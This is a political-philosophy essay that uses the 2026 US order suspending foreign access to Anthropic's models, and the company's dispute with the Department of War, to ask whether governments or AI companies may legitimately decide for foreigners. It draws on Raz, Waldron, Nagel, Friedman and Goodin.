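On 12 June 2026 the United States Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, saying it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

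Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Officials had told the company that they knew of a way around the safeguards meant to keep users from Fable 5's powerful cybersecurity abilities. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn 2026) reports the company's answer that the method was narrow and that people could get similar results from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had not restricted. Some observers suspected that the order was really a continuation of Anthropic's dispute with the defence department.

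The process gave foreigners no part in the decision. In *The Anthropic episode* (2026), Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, describes a reported ninety-minute ultimatum based on evidence that the government did not disclose. The government neither consulted nor notified its allies. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a group of trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described those approved as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The department withdrew the whole order on 30 June, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) records.

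European politicians reacted angrily. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, called the order a "kill switch". On the right, Jordan Bardella urged support for the French AI company Mistral, and on the left, Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of a digital colony of the United States. A spokesman for the European Commission said that Europe needed more technological sovereignty and that such measures should not discriminate against partners.

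Christakis thinks the "kill switch" charge is wrong. By his account, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for all users, so they do not seem to have wanted to keep them for Americans. But they had no clear legal power to force a withdrawal for everyone. American emergency economic powers require a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad, the Defense Production Act is mainly a tool for directing production, and no agency can recall an AI model the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against a drug. Export controls were available immediately, but they regulate what foreigners receive. He concludes that officials treated foreigners differently because of the legal tool they used, not because they were targeting Europe. He still considers the distinction a poor security measure, since it shut out a French expert defending a hospital but did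 not cover an American criminal.

Christakis's account of the motive is plausible. He wrote before the partial reopening, which put American organisations first and makes the burden look less equal than it did at the start. But the reopening is little evidence of what officials wanted on 12 June. If he is right, however, the government had a tool ready for cutting off foreigners and no comparable one for cutting off its own citizens, so American law gave more protection to people who could vote than to people who could not. Even the government's power over foreigners was doubtful. Mayer Brown notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export.

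### Whether withdrawing a model coerces anyone

If Abizadeh is right that a legal threat backed by force is coercion, the government coerced Anthropic. It is less clear that the government coerced the company's users abroad. An analyst in Lyon lost a tool, but nobody threatened her. Abizadeh says that having a valuable option at stake is not enough for his principle to apply.

States sometimes do coerce foreigners through companies. *Examining hidden coercion at state borders* discusses the penalties that governments impose on airlines for carrying passengers without the right documents, and treats the airline's refusal to carry them as a hidden form of state coercion. The June order also worked through a company, but a passenger who got past the airline would meet a border guard, whereas the analyst in Lyon had no service to use. So it seems more accurate to say that the order closed an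 option for her than that it coerced her.

Anthropic could have removed that option itself. It had already limited Mythos 5 to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure providers, and hardly anyone would say it was coercing the rest of the world by not selling to them.

Losing an option matters less when there are good alternatives. Miller compares states to a tennis club that stops admitting members. The people it turns away can usually join another club or start one, but if the club had the only suitable land within fifty miles, it might have to admit some of them. In June 2026, most users could switch to Anthropic's other models or to GPT-5.5. Banks and hospitals that needed the strongest available tool for finding security flaws had fewer substitutes.

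In the test case, foreigners might have no other options. Suppose a government or company halts every rival project and then refuses to let foreigners use its own AI. They cannot use another advanced system, and the actor will stop them by force if they try to build one. The refusal alone would only close one option, but together with the halt it is part of a coercive arrangement, and the actor would have to justify both.

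Withdrawal can also be worrying where no one uses force. Miglino (2021), in *A Proposed Solution*, argues against Miller that having many options is not enough for autonomy, because a person must also not be subject to someone else's will. Being subject to another's will seems closer to what worried the Europeans, who got the models back after eighteen days but had learned that one government could take them away overnight. They would depend in much the same way on a company that could withdraw a model whenever it chose.

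## Whether a state's authority reaches beyond its own citizens

A government that bans foreign AI projects by law claims a right to be obeyed. Governments make the same claim at home, and many of their citizens accept it. Philosophers have several explanations of why a state might have such a right, but they mostly developed them with citizens in mind. It isn't obvious how much of each explanation applies to people living in another country.

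### Consent, benefits and shared decisions

Consent gives states authority over some foreigners. Waldron (1993), in *Special Ties and Natural Duties*, gives the example of a New Zealander who visits France. By choosing to enter, he implicitly agrees to drive on the right and to pay the tax on his hotel room. Fair play also obliges him to obey French law, because he benefits from other people's obedience to it while he is there. Neither argument covers a developer in Seoul who has never visited the country that wants to stop her work. Her laboratory might have signed an agreement to stop when some outside body told it to, but that body could as easily be a company as a government.

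Joseph Raz doubts that consent can explain a state's authority even over its own citizens. Someone who agrees to obey another person for life gives up her independence and is subject to that person's will from then on, whatever she later wants. Her agreement can bind her only if there is a reason for such agreements to bind. The only good reason Raz can find is that obedience helps her do what she ought to do anyway, and that reason doesn't depend on her consent.

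Democratic participation might also explain authority. If six friends plan a trip together, nobody imposes the plan on anyone, because they all made it. Perhaps citizens likewise make their own laws. Raz objects that many people feel alienated from their country, and that telling them they passed the laws they detest does not answer their complaint. The developer in Seoul is even further removed, because the foreign government is not hers in any sense. Participation may be the best explanation of why an election gives a government authority at home, but it does not give that government authority over her.

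### Authority as a service

Raz's own view does not mention citizenship. His basic test is whether people comply better with the reasons they already have by following the authority's directives, and Darwall's financial expert seemed to pass it. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz pairs this test with a second condition, that complying with those reasons must be more important on the matter in question than deciding for oneself. Rules on the safety of medicines can meet both conditions, because most people cannot test a drug and do not need to judge its chemistry themselves to run their own lives, although whether to take the drug is a more personal decision.

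The developer in Seoul already has a strong reason not to build something that could kill everyone, and perhaps a reason to stop racing if her rivals would stop too. If she would act better on those reasons by obeying a foreign government than by relying on her own judgement, Raz's two conditions seem to give that government authority over her. They would also give authority to a company that understood the danger better than any government did, which is a realistic possibility because the leading AI companies build the most capable systems and see them first. The conditions would not rule out an authoritarian government either, because Raz denies that only democracies can be legitimate.

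But this kind of authority is narrow. A body that knows about workplace safety does not gain authority over home safety just because someone groups the two together. Similarly, an actor might have authority over dangerous experiments but none over how long its own project remains the only one. It might also judge the danger poorly because it stands to gain from a halt. Raz notes that drug laws may lack authority if they serve pharmaceutical companies instead of consumers.

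The people subject to an authority must also be able to find out that it meets the conditions. Raz thinks an actor has no authority if a reasonable enquiry would not show this, however good its orders are. How much enquiry is reasonable depends on what is at stake, so the developer could ask for a lot of evidence before shutting her laboratory. An actor that kept its evidence secret would probably fail this test. Raz allows people who identify with their country to trust its institutions on weaker evidence than they would otherwise need. The developer doesn't identify with a foreign country in this way, so its government may have to show her more evidence than it shows its own citizens.

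Another limit counts heavily against companies. Political authorities have to coordinate very large numbers of people, and Raz infers that only a body that many people already follow can have authority over such matters. Governments as we know them also need the right to use force against people who defy them and the ability to use it effectively. A government usually has the ability at home, and may have the right, while a company generally has neither. The difference is smaller abroad, because Koreans follow the Korean government, not the American one. In the test case, either the government or the company could stop the laboratory in Seoul by wiping its computers, but being able to do that doesn't mean people there follow its directives.

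The developer also has her own government, which may have told her to continue. Raz thinks that when authorities conflict, people should judge which is the more reliable guide. So the foreign actor would have to be a more reliable guide than the Korean government, not just the developer's own judgement.

Many philosophers think that Raz makes competence too important. Scott Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, argues that Raz's test does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. According to *The Limits of Razian Authority*, he worries that the test cannot deny legitimacy to a rational and expert dictator. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, similarly argues that the soundness of democratic decisions cannot fully explain their authority. If these critics are right, being good at judging AI risk would not be enough to give a company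 authority over its rivals. An elected government could add that it came to power by a fair procedure, but a foreign developer had no part in that procedure.

### Insiders and outsiders

John Rawls held that everyone has a natural duty to support and comply with just institutions that "exist and apply to us". This duty binds people whether or not they have agreed to it. Critics objected that it fails to explain why a New Zealander owes more to New Zealand than to France, if both are just. They also asked what it means for an institution to "apply" to someone, since any group can announce rules for everybody.

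Waldron answers the first objection with the example of a father who divides a cake equally among his five children. If a neighbour's child asks for an equal slice, the father can fairly refuse if that child has already had cake at home. A principle of justice can therefore be limited to certain people without being unfair to everyone else. For states, Waldron draws on Kant's view that people have a duty to accept common laws. This duty applies first to people who live close together, because they need to settle their conflicts before the whole world has such laws.

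He then supposes that an institution divides some resources between two people, A and B. It needs three rules:

- P1: A and B must each keep to a fair share.
- P2: A and B must accept the institution's supervision, including its rulings when they disagree about P1.
- P3: Nobody may undermine the institution's work.

P1 and P2 bind only A and B, who are insiders because the institution exists partly to do justice to their claims. P3 binds everyone, including outsiders who have no claims before the institution.

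Waldron's main example is the bombing of the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship that French agents sank in Auckland harbour in 1985, killing one man. The bombing would have been wrong even if New Zealand had had no laws. But French officials also obstructed the police investigation, and many people believed they urged their agents to lie in court. The officials had never consented to New Zealand's laws and had probably gained nothing from them. Waldron thinks they acted wrongly because everyone has a duty not to undermine just institutions anywhere.

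In the test case, the developer in Seoul is an outsider to the acting government. She must not bribe its judges or sabotage its inspections of its own laboratories, but she has no duty to accept its ruling that her project is too dangerous, because its institutions do not exist to do justice to her claims. Foreigners occasionally become insiders for a particular dispute, as when a French company does business in New Zealand and a court there has to settle a claim against it, but a laboratory that works only in Korea has not become an insider in this way.

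The government could reply that her project threatens to destroy its institutions, which would breach P3. This may be its best argument from natural duty, and it doesn't require her to be the government's subject. But every other just state could make the same complaint, and P3 also protects Korea. If the government sent agents to wreck a laboratory in Seoul and then shielded them from the Korean courts, it would be acting much as the French officials did. A company that did this would breach the same duty.

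*Waldron's Defence of the Natural Duty of Justice Revisited* objects that Waldron confuses the duty to support just institutions with a duty not to harm, and that his distinction between insiders and outsiders fails without a theory of fairness. If P3 is really a duty not to harm, the government has even less of a special claim, because people owe that duty to everyone, including companies' employees.

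### When the whole world needs one institution

Waldron thinks the limits of a state can change. As people deal with one another over greater distances, new conflicts arise and the legal framework has to grow. An outsider may sometimes justly demand to become an insider. For example, he thinks there may be no moral basis for condemning a Bangladeshi who interferes with a rich country's institutions to bring about a just scheme of global redistribution. If a single AI project can endanger everyone, developers on different continents are neighbours in Kant's sense, and they may need a common institution to settle which projects can continue.

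The acting government might then propose itself as that institution. Waldron sets three tests for an organisation that claims people's support. It must be just, it must be able to do what it sets out to do, and there must be a good reason to recognise it over any rival, such as that it is already dominant or that most people would choose it. An authoritarian government would probably fail the first test, since Waldron notes that most of us think a just institution must let the people under its jurisdiction vote on their disagreements. For the same reason, an elected government that passes this test at home could fail it if it ruled developers worldwide but let only its own citizens vote.

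Waldron doesn't require the organisation to be a state. Simmons had imagined a group in Montana that founds an institute to help philosophers and then bills every philosopher in the country, and he thought it obvious that they owe it nothing. Waldron agrees, but only because justice does not require anyone to give philosophers special help. He supposes instead that the group helps homeless people who receive less than justice entitles them to. If the institute is effective and nobody else is tackling the problem, he thinks people might be bound to send it the money it requests. A private body that prevented an AI catastrophe might have a similar claim, though the claim would be weaker wherever governments or international bodies were already trying to do the same.

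### Blake and Nagel on coercion at home

Some philosophers think that a state owes its own citizens much more than it owes anyone else. Michael Blake argues in *Distributive Justice, State Coercion, and Autonomy* (2001) that because a state forces its citizens to accept a system of property, contracts and taxes, it must justify that system to each of them, including the poorest. This makes inequality between citizens a matter of justice. The state owes less to foreigners who do not live under the system, though they are still entitled to the conditions they need to live autonomous lives.

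Nagel (2005), in *The Problem of Global Justice*, argues that a state coerces its citizens in their own name. It expects them to obey the law and treats them as its joint authors, so they share responsibility for what the state does. Miklosi (2016), *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice*, restates this as the view that socioeconomic justice applies only among people under the authority of the same political institutions, while everyone else is still owed respect for basic human rights and some humanitarian help. According to Nagel, a state that enforces immigration controls uses force against foreigners without acting in their name or asking them to uphold its laws. He concludes that it need not justify those laws to them in the way it must to citizens.

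This removes governments' authority abroad, even if they might welcome it as permission to act there with less justification. If a government may treat the developer in Seoul as an outsider because its laws are not made in her name, joint authorship gives her no reason to obey them. If it tells her that she has a duty to stop, it is asking her to accept its law, and by Nagel's reasoning she can ask why she should. Because the special relation that explains a state's authority at home is missing abroad, a statist has no general ground for ranking a foreign government above a foreign company.

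In *Nagel's Atlas* (2006), A. J. Julius objected that, on Nagel's view, a tyrant who stopped pretending to rule in his subjects' name would seem to owe them less than a government that claimed to represent them. The same problem would arise if an actor halted the world's AI projects and made no claim to represent anyone. Julius proposed that justice can apply wherever some people get others to act in ways that serve their ends, whether or not a state is involved. That would cover an actor that made its rivals stop and then profited from being the only one left. It is less clear which of the many ways people use one another should count.

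Cohen and Sabel (2006), in *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?*, distinguish weak statism, which holds that demands for equality arise only within a state, from strong statism, which adds that people owe one another only humanitarian duties outside it. They think people can owe one another a good deal more than humanitarian duties without owing equality. For example, a country cannot realistically leave the World Trade Organization, whose rules shape lives everywhere. People subject to such rules can ask the rule-makers to consider their interests and answer for their decisions, even if they cannot demand equal shares. A long worldwide halt would also need rules, about inspections and exceptions, so whoever ran it would seem to owe people at least the same consideration and accountability.

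Nagel suspected that effective but illegitimate international institutions might have to come before just ones, because states had also acquired power before their subjects demanded legitimacy. An actor planning a halt, whether a government or a company, could see itself as the first stage of this process. But Nagel was describing how justice might develop, and his prediction doesn't give anyone a right to start the process.

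### The cosmopolitan test

Cosmopolitans hold that duties of justice are owed to every person, wherever she lives. In *The Boundary of Justice and the Justice of Boundaries*, Tan describes a common defense of this view, which is to argue that the accepted reasons for equality within a state also apply globally. If it is unfair for a child's prospects to depend on her parents' class, it seems unfair for them to depend on her citizenship. Some cosmopolitans still want states to carry out most of these duties, as trustees of humanity.

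On this view, anyone who holds power over other people must be able to justify it to each of them. *Global Justice in a Globalizing World* proposes a weaker requirement that statists might also accept. People under a coercive order must at least be able to reject the claims of those who rule them, which requires some basic capacities. The paper infers that legitimacy requires ensuring that the global poor can meet their basic needs. For a halt to be legitimate, the shopkeeper in Nairobi would need enough income, education and information to object to what the actor was doing.

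Cosmopolitans would judge a state, like a firm, by how it treats the people under its power. By that test, a government that used its monopoly on advanced AI to enrich its own voters would do worse than a company that shared the benefits widely. Governments may well do better than companies in practice, but cosmopolitans would need evidence of that.

### Democratic control over companies

Terry Macdonald's view in *Democratizing Global 'Bodies Politic'* is more favourable to companies than most democratic theories. She defines public power as the institutional capacity to carry out collective decisions, and distinguishes it from the demos, the group that makes them. She argues that theorists have concentrated on who should vote and neglected what institutions can do. Much of the capacity to govern across borders now lies outside states, such as in supply chains and schemes that companies,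 governments and charities run together. She supports direct democratic control of both state and non-state institutions, instead of leaving all such control to nations or waiting for a world state.

A company could in principle exercise legitimate public power. If it can halt every other AI project, it has public power on a scale few governments have had, and the people whose lives it governs should be able to control how it uses that power. The same applies to a government that can do this, even if it already answers to its own voters.

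Macdonald accepts that including outsiders in a company's decisions often achieves little. Many companies consult local communities about pollution, but the consultation may be mere public relations if the company lacks the skill or will to set good environmental standards. People may gain more from a regulator that can pressure the company from outside. Under her approach, it might therefore be better for an AI company to hand a decision to a body equipped to make it than to hold a world vote and carry on.

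### Courts, legislatures and experience

Even if being a state confers no authority over foreigners, statists can still favour states over firms because states have institutions designed for governing. According to Waldron, political institutions can settle disputes, develop habits of impartiality, and gather enough force to uphold their rulings. Raz's *Why the State?* (2014) describes state law as the most comprehensive form of legal organisation within its domain. A legislature can question ministers and change a bad rule, and a court can hear someone who thinks an official has misapplied it. Companies have boards and complaints departments, but they have little experience of deciding between people's rights. In *The Future of State Sovereignty* (2017), Raz adds that international bodies lack the loyalty that successful states attract, and an AI company presumably lacks it too.

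This is a good reason to expect a government to run a long halt better than a company would. It is weaker in the first week, when legislatures and courts probably won't have time to do much. It also depends on the government, since an authoritarian state may have long experience of governing but courts that never rule against it.

The harder problem is that these institutions developed to serve insiders. Their impartiality is mostly between citizens, and experience of governing at home did not make states fair when they ruled foreigners without their consent, as in colonial empires. The United States has strong courts and an elected legislature, yet foreigners had no part in the process that led to its order of June 2026. A legislature could improve on this by giving foreign laboratories the right to see the evidence against them and to contest a halt before an independent judge. A company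 could promise something similar, but it would be promising to obey a tribunal it had set up itself. Until a government extends such rights to foreigners, its courts and legislature give the developer in Seoul little reason to prefer it to a company.

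## A government's duty to citizens compared with a firm's duty to shareholders

Officials favour citizens partly because their job requires it. A government holds power on its citizens' behalf and has a duty to use it for their good, and a company's directors have a similar duty to its shareholders. Lawyers call such duties fiduciary. The shopkeeper in Nairobi is neither a citizen of the acting country nor a shareholder in the company, so neither actor owes her a fiduciary duty. Most people are in her position, since the United States has about 4% of the world's population and far fewer people own shares in any one company.

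A government must give extra weight to its citizens' interests, and a firm to its shareholders' interests, while the decision each makes affects billions of other people. This duty may give citizens or shareholders a reason to trust the decision, but it gives outsiders some reason to be suspicious of it. The parallel holds even if the two duties differ in strength or source.

How suspicious she should be depends on how heavily the actor favours its own group. Suppose it counts a gain to the group *w* times as heavily as an equal loss to outsiders. It will then go ahead with a plan whenever

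*w* × (the group's total gain) > (outsiders' total loss).

If *w* is 2, a gain of 10 to the group is enough to justify any loss to outsiders below 20. The formula does not include the group's size, so a company is not more dangerous to each outsider just because it has few shareholders, although it leaves more people outside. The danger depends on the weighting and on how much the group could gain at other people's expense. Citizens or shareholders could gain a great deal from having the only advanced AI project still running.

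### What directors owe shareholders

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where directors have a duty of care (to inform themselves properly before deciding) and a duty of loyalty (to put the company and its shareholders ahead of their own interests). Judges rarely overrule an honest and informed business decision, so directors can pay generous wages or give to charity if they can connect the spending to the company's long-term value. Courts in other states have taken a similar approach. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court ordered the Ford Motor Company to pay a large dividend, after Henry Ford said he wanted to spread the benefits of industry to more people. But the court refused to stop him from expanding his factories, because judges are not business experts.

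Directors have less freedom when someone offers to buy the whole company. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Ortutay (2026) reports law professor Stavros Gadinis's example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Even if the directors had thought Musk would police public debate unfairly, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. The directors of an ordinary AI company could face the same problem if a reckless buyer made a high enough offer.

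Directors may not knowingly make a company break the law, however profitable that would be. In the test case, a company that sabotaged a laboratory in Seoul therefore could not defend itself by citing its duty to shareholders. A government can often authorise under its own law what would be a crime for a company, as states do when they send spies abroad. In this respect, a government's duty to citizens leaves it freer to harm foreigners than a company's duty to shareholders does.

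### Friedman's case against public-spirited executives

The best-known defence of putting shareholders first is Milton Friedman's 1970 essay *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*. Friedman, an economist, argued that an executive is an employee of the company's owners, who generally want him to make as much money as possible within the law and ordinary ethical custom. If he spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires, he lowers the owners' returns, raises customers' prices or cuts workers' wages. In Friedman's view, he is in effect taxing these people and deciding how to spend the proceeds. Elections, legislatures and courts constrain government taxation, but nobody elected the executive. Friedman also doubted that running a company well teaches anyone how to solve social problems such as inflation.

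Friedman's argument is about standing, because it applies even if the executive spends the money wisely. It counts heavily against a company that halts the world's AI projects for humanity's sake, since the company would impose a far larger cost on far more people than Friedman's executive does. But if the halt delays cheaper medicines, an elected government that orders it also in effect taxes a shopkeeper in Nairobi without giving her a vote. Friedman could leave pollution to a government that the affected people had elected, but no such government exists for the whole world.

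Friedman defended ordinary profit-seeking on the condition that a company stays within the rules of the game, which for him meant open and free competition without deception or fraud. Customers who dislike a company's terms can then go elsewhere, which limits how much its partiality to shareholders can harm them. A company that halted all its rivals would end the competition that this defence depends on.

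Friedman allowed that people might set up a corporation for a charitable purpose, such as running a hospital, and that its managers should then pursue that purpose instead of profit. An AI company whose investors agreed from the start to serve humanity would therefore not be misusing their money. But their agreement would not entitle the company to impose burdens on everyone else.

### Goodin's division of labour

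In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), his account of duties to compatriots, Robert Goodin points out that governments may treat their own citizens worse than foreigners in some ways, although people usually assume that a special relationship means owing someone more. For example, governments may conscript citizens but generally not foreigners. Goodin considers whether a country is like a club whose members contribute for their mutual benefit. This would explain why citizens have to make sacrifices, but not why a country supports people whose disabilities prevent them from ever contributing, or why it excludes foreign residents who contribute a great deal.

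Goodin's own explanation begins with duties that everyone owes to everyone. People often fulfil these duties better by dividing them up. If every bather on a crowded beach tries to rescue the same drowning swimmer, they get in one another's way, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. Hospitals assign patients to particular doctors for a similar reason. In his view, states divide up the work of protecting people, and each state's special duty to its citizens is its share of a general duty.

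A state's special duty to its own citizens cannot excuse it from helping people who have been left without protection. If a hospital forgets to assign a doctor to a patient, the whole staff is responsible for her. Likewise, all states are responsible for a refugee whom no state protects, and for people whose own state has too few resources to protect them. Goodin concludes that in the world as it is, putting compatriots first is often wrong.

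David Miller objected in *On Nationality* (1995) that a sensible division of labour would not put the poorest countries in charge of the poorest people. He took this as a sign that duties to compatriots have some other basis. Goodin could reply that the present division is a bad one, so the general duty has to cover the people it leaves unprotected.

The shopkeeper's own government, Kenya, may be unable to protect her from a dangerous AI project on another continent, or from whoever halts it. On Goodin's view, some of the responsibility for her then passes to actors that can protect her. These could include a company, since his argument does not require the protector to be a public body. However, a duty to protect her does not give an actor the powers that a government has over its own citizens. The United States could order American laboratories to stop for the good of the world, much as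 it may conscript Americans, but it would need a different justification for giving orders to a laboratory in Seoul.

Friedman's view also implies a division of labour, in which companies make money while governments set the rules and deal with social problems. This division works badly for people whom no effective government protects from companies. So neither defence of partiality does much to justify a decision that mostly affects people whom the system was supposed to look after but doesn't.

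### How citizens differ from shareholders

Most citizens got their citizenship at birth and cannot easily leave their state. They depend on it for police, courts and much else, so it has a strong reason to put them first. Shareholders choose to invest and can usually sell their shares within minutes. Their claim on the firm is more like one based on a promise, because they invested on the understanding that directors would look after their money.

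Neither of these reasons explains why the shopkeeper should accept the arrangement. In *Relationships and Responsibilities* (1997), Samuel Scheffler discusses what he calls the distributive objection, that special duties can give the members of a relationship an unfair advantage over everyone else. The objection applies to citizenship and also to relationships that all the members joined voluntarily, because in both cases the people who lose by the arrangement did not agree to it.

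Citizens have equal votes, while shareholders usually vote in proportion to their shares. Equal voting is fairer to citizens, and it might help foreigners indirectly. A national electorate includes poor people, sick people and people who could lose their jobs to AI, so a policy that suits them is more likely to suit people elsewhere than one designed for investors. But foreigners gain only from the benefits and protections that cross borders. A government could spend its gains from AI on its own unemployed and leave foreigners with nothing.

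A foreigner would find it easier to become a shareholder than to become an American citizen. But one share gives her almost no influence, voting by wealth disadvantages most of the world, and the founders may keep control anyway. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects Anthropic's founders to do so. Foreigners probably get more protection from a company's wish to keep them as customers. Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* points out that a consumer company would take a ridiculous business risk if it announced that it would not protect the privacy of non-Americans. Governments seldom lose elections because foreigners dislike them. Still, a company that had just halted all its competitors would have much less reason to worry about losing customers.

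The difference that counts most clearly against governments is that they pursue security against foreigners, while companies seldom have armies or military enemies. A company normally sees the developer in Seoul as a competitor, and perhaps a future employee. A government may see her laboratory as a source of military power for another country, and might want to keep it shut long after the danger to humanity has passed.

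Some AI companies, however, take their own country's side. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that it was vital for America and other democracies to use AI to protect themselves and defeat their "autocratic adversaries". He added that the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Someone in China could not count on such a company to be more impartial than the American government.

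### States as trustees and companies with public charters

Eyal Benvenisti argues in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013) that states already have duties to consider foreigners. This gives governments a reply to the claim that they owe foreigners no more than companies do. He compares a state in the past to the owner of a separate mansion, and a state today to the owner of a flat in a crowded building, where each household constantly affects the others. In his view, governments may put their citizens first, but they should take account of the foreigners they affect, give them a chance to be heard, and avoid harming them when they can do so without making their own people worse off.

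Even these modest duties would matter in the test case. A government could often show foreign experts its evidence, or let foreign hospitals use its AI after the halt, without much loss to its citizens. The United States consulted no allies on the June 2026 order on foreign access, and the order seems to fall short of what Benvenisti asks.

Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent go further in *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016), arguing that international law entrusts states with public power that they must use on behalf of everyone subject to it, including foreigners. They also argue that states are joint trustees for humanity in some matters, such as control of the Earth's territory. If they are right, a state has an office under international law that no company holds. But the office mainly gives each state power within its own jurisdiction. If the United States imposed a halt in Seoul, it would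 interfere with Korea's part of the trust, and being a trustee for humanity would not by itself entitle it to overrule another trustee.

Companies can also adopt duties to humanity. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, a legal form that commits a business to a public purpose as well as to profit. Anthropic's stated purpose in its 2021 founding certificate was to develop AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (Willison, 2026). Later versions say "for the long term benefit of humanity".

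Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. The main difference from an ordinary corporation is that directors may accept lower profits for the sake of these other interests or the public benefit. In Gadinis's example, this form is meant to let directors refuse a high bid from someone they think would harm the public. The law does not specify how much profit they should give up. Ortutay reports that experts think Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

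The charter names all of humanity as the beneficiary, so on paper it gives foreigners more than many governments do, but foreigners cannot enforce it. Under Delaware's statute, directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because those people have an interest in the stated benefit. Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the company's shares can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. In a listed company, holding shares worth at least $2 million is enough if that is less than 2%. Shareholders can also vote to remove the public purpose from the charter.

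Investors also have stronger rights to information than other people affected by a company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else. This emphasis is unsurprising because securities law exists to protect investors, but no comparable rule requires the company to explain those other risks to a shopkeeper in Nairobi.

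A state's duties as a trustee have a similar weakness. A court can normally remove a private trustee who ignores the beneficiaries, but no court can remove a government for ignoring foreigners, though its own voters can if they care enough. In both cases, outsiders depend largely on insiders to enforce a duty that may conflict with the insiders' own interests.

An actor also cannot gain a right to decide for people by declaring itself their trustee. A company that adopts a charter for humanity takes on duties but gains no right to give orders, and the same is true of a neighbour who repairs an absent owner's house.

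### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic, a company with a charter of this kind, came into conflict with an elected government in early 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its AI model, Claude, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) asked the company in autumn 2025 to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but would not allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

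On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a category Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designation followed in early March.

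Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said such decisions belonged to the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives". Voters can hold a president responsible for a war at the polls, but not a supplier. The department also had a practical worry. One of its officials said that Anthropic had proposed, at a December meeting, that the military call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Thayer (2026), writing for a conservative think tank in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

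Anthropic accepted part of this argument. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that it was free to choose another supplier. His argument was about what his own company would provide. He thought current AI was too unreliable to select and attack targets without human involvement, though he did not rule out such weapons in future. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

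Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, agreed that a company may decide which uses of its product to sell, and that a government which dislikes the terms should buy something else instead of trying to destroy the company. That seems right for an ordinary sale, where refusing to help with something is different from deciding whether it happens. The distinction would matter less if only one company could supply the technology, but in this case the department had alternatives. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* reports that in May the department announced agreements with eight other companies to use their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use".

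Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech, denied it a fair process and exceeded its authority under the first law. She found that Anthropic could not access or shut down its models once the military had deployed them. Her order left the department free to choose its suppliers.

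A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law on 25 September, by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable to worry that heavily restricted models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not yet decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

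The rulings concern an American company's rights against its own government, so they settle little about who should decide for people abroad. Lin suggested that the first law lacks the usual protections for contractors facing exclusion because Congress presumably expected most of the hostile actors it covered to be foreigners, who have no constitutional right to due process.

### Surveillance of everyone else

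Anthropic and the department both treated surveillance as a question about Americans. Anthropic refused only mass domestic surveillance, and Amodei said the company supported lawful foreign intelligence work. The department's standard of "all lawful uses" left foreigners with only the limited protection that American law gave them. Irion (2026), in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, explains that the Fourth Amendment limits surveillance of communications within the United States, while other American rules authorise the interception of foreigners' communications abroad. OpenAI, which made its own agreement with the department, then had to clarify its contract's safeguards, especially those on surveillance of US citizens.

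Even proposals to improve Anthropic's policy kept the division between Americans and foreigners. Wittes observed that "mass surveillance" has no settled meaning in American law, and suggested defining it as the covert collection of bulk data on large numbers of Americans without a warrant or other legal process. His definition would still not protect a foreigner, such as an analyst in Lyon.

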